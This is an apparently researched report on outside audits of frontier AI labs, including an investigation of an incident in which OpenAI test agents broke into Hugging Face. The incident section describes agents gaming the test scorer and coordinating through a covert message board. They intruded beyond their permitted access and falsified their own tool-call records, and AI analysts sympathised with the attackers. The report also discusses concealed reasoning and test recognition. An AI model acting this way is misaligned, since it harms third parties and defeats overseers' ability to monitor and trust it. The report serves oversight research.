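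One interview is weak support for an answer. If a fifth of the employees with relevant knowledge would contradict the answer, one random interview has a 20% chance of revealing this, and ten have an 89% chance. Volunteers are not a random sample, because employees who disagree with the company may be more eager or more afraid than others to talk to an auditor.

METR achieved more with written questions. It asked for details in five areas, including how far training might have discouraged the model from revealing its reasoning. A model that loses points for writing about misbehaviour may learn to stop writing about it but continue misbehaving. Anthropic had first answered that this pressure was negligible. After METR's request, it investigated further, found that this might not have been true, and revised parts of its report. The evidence was presumably already in the training records, but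 nobody had examined it closely enough before METR asked.

In other areas METR had to rely on Anthropic's word. It could not verify the company's estimates of how much *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for improvements in methods) separated one model from the next. It also relied on Anthropic's statement that the company had received no whistleblower reports of sabotage-related failures to follow its safety policy.

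METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review had raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report. Two of the remaining significant issues were about hidden reasoning. METR thought that the model might conceal bad goals by habit without writing about concealment, and might recognise a test without writing that it had. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

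METR considered these problems tolerable partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. That reason weakens as models become more capable. METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, because a company's statement that it found nothing concerning is only as reliable as its search for incidents.

Anthropic had the right under a nondisclosure agreement to review METR's text before publication. They had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and not judge the conclusions. Anthropic requested no changes. METR also commented on the passages Anthropic had removed from its own public report. It found the redactions justified and said only those about effective compute and the differences between models were material to its assessment. Readers therefore knew roughly what they were missing, although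 METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. These limits match the low grade Brundage and colleagues gave the work.

METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. During the review, on 3 March, Anthropic gave METR a new version of the 11 February report, so METR (2026) published two versions of its review and explained the differences. This suggests that auditors who review documents need to record which version they read, just as they record which weights they tested.

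### One report on four companies

METR's next large review, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was published in May and covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. It also provided confidential information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its work was progressing. METR added its own tests, public documents and the findings of a recent exercise in which red-teamers worked inside Anthropic.

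METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means were the harmful things that agents could do, motive was whether they might try, and opportunity was whether they could succeed despite the safeguards. Tests of a model can provide much of the evidence on means but far less on opportunity, which depends on matters such as who watches the agents and what happens after an alarm. METR had to ask the companies about those matters.

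It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially in the following months and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

The companies had less control over METR's public report than Anthropic had in 2025. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which confidential information METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice one week before publication and made minor edits in response to comments.

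METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls its review of four companies the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. METR is judging its own work, but it was frank about the weaknesses. The most important is that a company could leave without METR telling the public, as long as the company had not yet approved the use of its confidential information. If a fifth company had joined, learned that METR thought poorly of its monitoring, and left, the published report on the other four would have been the same. There is no sign that this happened, but because it was possible, the four companies might make the industry look better than it is.

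METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. It also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful editor would drop such a claim, but the lack of comparisons is a greater loss because a government or customer choosing between the four companies would want them.

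### Promises of employee-like access

Both reviews depended on what companies chose to send. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Reuters reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

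The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

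Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted only confidential information and did not seek to approve whole reports.

Redaction is harder than these replies suggest, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, how Anthropic trained its model's reasoning was commercially sensitive and also central to METR's doubts in 2025. If a company can remove such facts, it may leave a critical conclusion without visible support, which readers will find easier to dismiss.

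On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give METR employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

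Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact some information. The highest tier, which only METR was using in October, gives evaluators employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

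If a company must approve evaluators' reports before publication, the published reports can together mislead the public even if each one is honest. Suppose ten evaluators examine a flawed safeguard and four find the flaw. If the company blocks those four reports, the public sees only the six clean ones.

OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The first assessment by METR, a nonprofit, covers misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR had wanted. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR had proposed studying a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

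Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It looks like what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, which does not test the developer's claims.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in some detail. For six weeks, Transluce staff can work with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and review selected tests of whether models behave as intended. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which is useful because readers can then judge the refusals for themselves. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

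The companies' control over publication differs considerably between these engagements:

| Engagement | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|
| METR's 2025 sabotage review | Anthropic reviewed the text first and requested no changes |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Each company approved disclosures of its own confidential information, but not the report |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question |
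| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because outsiders know least about those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, so somebody above the company's managers will read them, but the public will not.

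Critics also object to the limits on conversations. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

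The lack of Slack access matters because messages that staff wrote during a release week show what they thought before they knew how things would turn out. That makes the messages closer to a log than an interview held months later would be. They would also help auditors check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None of the four assessments covers this question, and thezvi notes that nobody is checking it. It is a question about events, and it would be among the easier ones to audit with the right documents and staff.

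Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo secured "meta-transparency" rights, which allow it to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. But OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, Mother Jones reports, and these grounds are broad.

### Who pays and who chooses

METR does not accept payment for assessing risks, although companies give it access and free tokens to use their models. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

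Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. Accenture seems to fail this condition. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, does the evaluations, which separates the evaluators from the staff of the joint business group, but Accenture still has a commercial interest in both.

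Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose access to the next model, which it needs for its main work. METR took no money for the *Frontier Risk Report* and still softened its approach to keep companies involved. METR and Redwood Research also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders influenced how they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face investigation.

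Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because an evaluator with access to unreleased models could do serious damage. But a company that picks both the organisation and the individuals can avoid its most demanding critics without giving a reason.

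METR and Apollo have both published results that embarrassed their hosts or raised awkward questions for them, so their dependence doesn't mean they would hide a serious finding. But a critical finding from a dependent auditor deserves more weight than a reassuring one, because the auditor had reasons not to publish criticism.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews work only if staff are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

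Two of the three link their dismissal to contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

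OpenAI disputes their account. It said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI has not said publicly exactly what the three did, so outsiders have no good way to decide between the accounts.

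The dismissals may make audits harder whichever account is right. The three warned in a public letter that their former colleagues had become more reluctant to speak. This is plausible, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an auditor are safe. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators.

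A company does need rules about what its staff may disclose. It could write them down and give the auditor a copy before an audit starts, so that both employees and the auditor know which subjects staff may not discuss. In its October proposal, METR asks for private staff interviews, which would also help, because an employee who has to ask permission to talk in effect tells the employer the topic.

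### A market for auditors

One proposed remedy is for governments to license auditors. Keller Scholl describes and criticises the idea in an opinion piece for Transformer. Under a proposal by the nonprofit Fathom, the government would set outcome-based safety standards and license *independent verification organisations*. Developers could voluntarily seek certification from one of these organisations in exchange for partial protection from liability. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023.

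Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market of this kind will favour speed and low cost over safety, because developers want light oversight and would take their business to whichever verifier offered it. Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more lenient competitor. Ratings stopped matching the real risks, even though the government had certified the agencies.

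Supporters of licensed verifiers answer that a verifier can lose its licence if its clients fail to meet the government's standards. They also expect competition to produce better ways of measuring safety. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, thinks separate verifiers could keep technical facts apart from political decisions. Hadfield and Clark would also let verifiers penalise developers, so that a verifier would have an option short of dropping a client.

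The threat to withdraw a licence is weak when the harm is rare. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year if it verifies carefully, and a 3% chance if it verifies carelessly. Its chance of going five years without one is 95% with careful verification and still 86% with careless verification. A government that judged developers by outcomes alone could barely tell which had been careful. Scholl makes a related point about the rating agencies, whose penalties came about a decade late and never threatened their survival.

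Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl objects that this would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. Supporters might reply that a regulator could preserve an incentive to improve by giving more assignments to verifiers that catch more planted faults. The regulator could also pay auditors from a common fund and recheck some of their work, as researchers did in an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

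### What the rules ask for

According to ITPro, OpenAI says its November assessments support its commitments under the voluntary White House accord. The accord sets no audit standard, so it is hard to say what kind of assessment would fail to support those commitments.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. Companies sign the code voluntarily, as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Tests under the code should be scientifically rigorous, but each developer sets its own criteria for accepting the risk.

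Two California bills from 2025 focused on auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in court, much as Fathom proposes. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for the competence of organisations that certify companies' *AI management systems* and for how they conduct audits. An AI management system is a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. Because certification covers these policies and procedures, a company can hold a valid certificate without anyone having tested whether its newest model is dangerous.

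None of these documents defines how much evidence is enough to call a frontier model safe, so METR had to use its own working rule in 2025. It considered the evidence reasonably complete because there were few areas where a little more information from Anthropic could have significantly changed its opinion. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the auditor's opinion, so a trusting auditor will consider the evidence complete sooner than a sceptical one.

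## An investigation from logs: the Hugging Face attack

The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, had two records of the same events. They could compare the two to help judge whether their evidence was complete, rather than relying on opinion alone.

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of the tasks were impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave messages for one another in an internal system that supplies software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board. They were trying to trick the software that scored the test, and many sought private data at Hugging Face that might show how it worked. On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 had joined the attack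 by 13 July, when Hugging Face shut out the last of them.

### Logs that nobody was reading

OpenAI's systems kept transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning during the attack, but the company did not know what its agents were doing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

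Hugging Face found the attack with AI-assisted software that looks for unusual activity, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The break-in happened on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) that he was "not really sure" why any frontier developer wouldn't constantly monitor its agents' logs. The logs contained some obvious warning signs. One agent that found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning. The board appeared late on 8 July, more than two days before the break-in. If a program had flagged such passages and someone had been available to read the alarms, OpenAI might have had time to stop the test.

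### Messages and transcripts

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe what they could establish after the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth, and used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. They published their findings on 26 August.

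The investigators' first record was a copy of the message board. The board was in a part of the software system that held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these entries began with "zz", which the agents put at the start of their messages. More than a million of those were fragments of some 6,000 files that the agents had split up to share, and only about 63,000 were individual messages. An OpenAI researcher helped the investigators examine the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate communication.

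The second record was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including the agent's unedited reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The transcripts showed what the model had done, but nobody could repeat the test with different instructions to see how its behavior would change.

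The transcripts also gave only approximate times for the start and end of each run, with no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a web server, and estimated the times in between.

To test this method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test probably understates the method's errors, because known times tend to occur close together and the errors are larger where known times are sparse. Readers can trust the broad sequence of the attack, but claims about which of two agents had an idea first are less certain.

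### The first 285 transcripts

OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts on their first visit, and another 200 or so after they asked for more. They learned only on the second visit how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. Its staff had searched for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of the vulnerabilities the agents used or of Hugging Face's internal systems.

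This is a sensible way to start a security investigation because it finds the transcripts that look most like a break-in, but it doesn't show how much of the attack is missing from them. The investigators therefore drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those fifteen to agents in their 285 transcripts.

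OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. Both counts were too small to give a reliable percentage, so OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 messages. About 300 of these were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced a quarter of those 300 to the transcripts it had supplied. Allowing for missed matches, the true share was perhaps 30%.

On 3 August, the investigators proposed collecting a broader set of data, but said they could continue without it if their report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it because gathering the data would take substantial extra time. It reversed that decision after the investigators wrote in their 7 August draft that they probably had data on only a minority of the relevant activity.

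| Visit | Main new evidence | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 selected transcripts; the full message board, late on the last day | The investigators could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | An explanation of how OpenAI had selected the transcripts | They found that most of the attack activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | They could trace most messages and reconstruct the agents' projects |

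For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for transcripts of the test from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location. The investigators could say exactly what this search should have caught, and it did not depend on anyone's idea of a suspicious transcript.

The additional transcripts changed how the investigators understood the attack. They had seen the word "PHASEONE" many times and assumed it was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They also discovered that agents had falsified some of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A report based on the first 285 transcripts could have described every one accurately and still left out both findings.

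### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators repeated their completeness test on the larger set. They again drew 100 random messages, excluding the file fragments, and had an AI system search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

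Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

The second figure is lower because many transcripts had gaps. Some ended too early, and others lost a stretch when an agent's virtual machine reset to an earlier state, which also erased the agent's memory of that time. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it could see messages it had sent but did not remember sending. The investigators separately estimated that resets had removed 3–4% of the activity, which is consistent with the message test. An auditor who only counted files would have found one for nearly every agent and missed these gaps.

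The 90% figure is approximate. If 93 of 100 messages have a matching action, the true share could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. The figure is still much better evidence of completeness than a developer's assurance that it has sent everything relevant.

The test worked because the board was a separate record of what the agents had done, but the test could not detect activity that left no trace on the board. OpenAI estimated that the board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within its software system. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services. An agent that helped with the attack without using the board could be missing from both records.

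The board itself may also have been altered. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of machines that ran the software system, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators found agents that had tried to delete or edit messages but none that had succeeded, though they had no transcripts of the later break-in to OpenAI's systems. A copy of the board made on 13 July and stored elsewhere would have removed most of this doubt.

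### Records falsified by the agents

About 7% of the transcripts contained tool-call records that the agents had falsified.

The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. The investigators found no sign that the agents had falsified records to deceive people. All the false entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. But their search had missed some, including one by the agent that founded the message board, so the true share of false entries is probably higher.

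More skilful falsification might leave no evidence. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened because they would expect to see some attempts between the crude experiments and a perfect deception, and they saw none. The argument is reasonable for a single week in July, but it would be weaker for a later model that had already learned to falsify skilfully.

The system under audit falsified the records, apparently without the company's knowledge, whereas auditors usually worry that a company's staff might do so. Hashing would not have helped, because the entries were false from the start. The agent must be unable to tamper with the recorder, and the auditor needs a second record of each important action from the system the agent acted on. For example, if a transcript shows that an agent only read a file on another company's server, that company's log should show the same.

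In these transcripts, the agents' reasoning also helped to expose the false entries. The agents wrote openly about wanting to tamper with the record of their actions, and a search found no evidence that they had disguised their reasoning to fool the scorer. The investigators are not sure why, but they suggest that the agents may have been unconcerned about who read their reasoning because OpenAI avoids training on it. Auditors can't assume that the next model's reasoning will be as open.

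### AI systems as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens, and one person would need about 65 working years to read them. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, enough for software to process all 2.6 billion in under seven minutes.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of this work. It searched the full set 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to warn them. It explained what was happening in each passage it flagged and rated the passage's importance. Other AI agents then examined the results and wrote summaries.

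These AI analysts made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action.

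Errors of this kind are more worrying than missing data because they are all biased in the same direction. If every summary is slightly too favorable, reading more summaries won't correct the overall impression, so a person has to go back to the transcripts.

The definition also affected the numbers. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, looser searches that included some other kinds of tampering gave about 50%. As with METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, a person had to decide what counted before software could produce a figure.

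The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could not check all of them. They did not have time to read much of the analysis of how the agents organised their teams. Some of the evidence on motives is also unconfirmed. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and classified 97 of them as seeking information about the scoring software or access to it. This fits the passages the investigators read themselves, but they did not inspect the 100 classifications in detail.

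GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice for reading the transcripts because agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their analysts had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed a lie. Future investigators could give a sample of the transcripts to a model from another company and compare the answers. A developer may object to sending confidential reasoning to a competitor, in which case an open model running on its own machines would be safer.

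Even so, the investigators say that they could not have done the work in the available time without AI. It was most useful when its answers were easy to check. When an AI analyst traced a message, it could cite a specific action in a transcript, which a person could look up in a minute. Its summary of why an agent had joined the attack was harder to verify, because a person might have to check it against millions of tokens.

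### What the investigators learned by asking

The nine researchers gave the investigators information they could not get from the transcripts. They explained how OpenAI had assembled the datasets, which the investigators needed to know to judge what was missing. Several said that the models involved had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. One said OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate with other agents in certain situations, which might explain why the agents followed instructions from the board so readily.

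The last two points suggest that earlier training partly caused the attack. An investigator who had only the July transcripts might have concluded that the behaviour began in July. But the agreement with OpenAI did not allow the investigators to investigate the role of earlier training further.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, from when agents first gained administrator control of the software system to the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. OpenAI had replaced the system with a fresh copy on 6 July to fix a security problem, and it told the investigators that this had erased the earlier messages. They saw one transcript from before that date and otherwise had OpenAI's formal statement that no critical steps were missing.

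The agreement listed seven questions, on matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI asked for the question about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. That was fair, because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way.

The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for companies to keep systematic records of serious incidents and let outsiders investigate their root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's terms left out three of the topics METR had proposed: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators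 also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

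OpenAI published its own account on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims, so the shared publication date does not mean that one report confirms the other.

### The dispute over independence

Critics say an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied all the transcripts, and could cut the text. It could also refuse to invite the same people next time. Some compare this unfavourably with air crash investigations, where the airline doesn't decide what investigators may examine or publish.

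The investigators accept part of this criticism, including the point that their worry about deterring other companies affected the report. But they stand by their findings, and they say that OpenAI answered their questions openly and provided more data when asked. They think the exercise sets a strong precedent.

Their findings partly support this defence. The report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, some of which was discovered only because OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts. There is no evidence that OpenAI used its power over the text to reverse a conclusion.

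The limits on scope are a more serious objection than the redactions. The investigators could tell readers whether a redacted passage was important, but they never saw the evidence about the agents' training or the later break-in to OpenAI's systems. Readers therefore have a fairly reliable account of what the agents did in one week, but no independent account of why OpenAI had trained agents that would do it or whether its repairs were adequate.

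The access also depended too much on OpenAI's goodwill. On 3 August the company chose to continue with transcripts covering perhaps 30% of the attack activity, and the investigators were prepared to publish from them. OpenAI later changed its mind, but the published terms did not require it to. Both companies later promised employee-like access, which might reduce this dependence if evaluators can search the logs themselves. It would be simpler for the initial agreement to let investigators set the search rule and check the result against a second record before they start writing.

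## What happened when automatic recording replaced inspectors in other fields

Few studies in AI compare automatic logs with human auditors, and nobody has repeated the Hugging Face investigation with logs alone. Other fields have more experience. China automated its air pollution monitoring, the United States required logging devices in trucks, and nuclear inspectors have long used unattended cameras. A trial in India tested human auditors under two sets of incentives. This trial is relevant because the value of a log depends partly on how good the auditors it replaces were.

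The results in these fields depended on who controlled the instrument, whether it measured what people cared about, and how people changed their behaviour once it was running.

### Air pollution in China

China's central government judges city leaders partly on air quality. For years it relied on readings from local environmental bureaus and did not validate them, so a bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. The government then ordered 190 cities to join an automated national network by January 2014.

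Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 monitoring stations in 123 of these cities. They looked mainly at PM10, airborne particles no more than ten micrometres across. The readings now went to the central government in real time, and software raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent. The stations kept the same PM10 instruments and method of measurement, so a sudden change in the reported figures had to come from the air or from the reporting.

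To look for such a change, the researchers used a method called *regression discontinuity*:

1. They lined up each station's daily readings by the number of days before or after automation.
2. They removed the differences that the station, the month and the weather could explain.
3. They fitted one line to the readings shortly before automation and another to those shortly after.
4. They measured the gap between the two lines on the day of the switch.

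Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and neither did the monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities. Pollution had apparently stayed the same, so the bureaus had been underreporting it.

The data on other pollutants fit this explanation. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not clearly change. PM10 determined the government's pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had little reason to falsify readings for the other two.

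Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities, and it was positive and statistically significant in 33. In 12 cities, the estimate exceeded 75 micrograms. Underreporting was greater in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, where leaders had more to hide.

The study has some weaknesses. Cities could automate before their deadline, so a city might have chosen a clean season to disguise the jump. However, the 84 cities that switched on the deadline had an even larger average jump, of 57 micrograms. The government also began to require 20 hours of readings for a valid daily PM10 figure, up from 12, but the researchers found that this could not explain the result. They could not fully separate the effect of automation from that of sending the data straight to the central government, because both happened at once. Since the PM10 instruments didn't change, most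 of the improvement probably came from ending local control of the figures.

Some officials then tampered with the air that reached the instruments. A court in Xi'an imprisoned seven people, including two former heads of district environmental offices, according to Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017). Court records showed that four government employees had tampered with the equipment 28 times in February and early March 2016 (Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018)). Hashing the data would not have revealed the tampering, because the monitors correctly recorded air that had passed through cotton.

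In 2016 the central government also moved control of data collection from cities to third-party operators, a change examined in *Strategic capture* (2025). Even so, people physically tampered with six automatic stations in the city of Linfen more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018, according to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data*. The newspaper reported that the national monitoring centre eventually noticed abnormal data and the ministry sent inspectors, who found the tampering. Software helped to expose the fraud, but this took almost a year and inspectors still had to visit the stations.

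### Paid auditors in India

Human auditors can be just as unreliable as local officials. In Gujarat, India, factories with a high potential for pollution had to submit an audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, because auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

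Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly put about half of 473 factories into a treatment group and left the rest under the old rules. The treatment had four parts:

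- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
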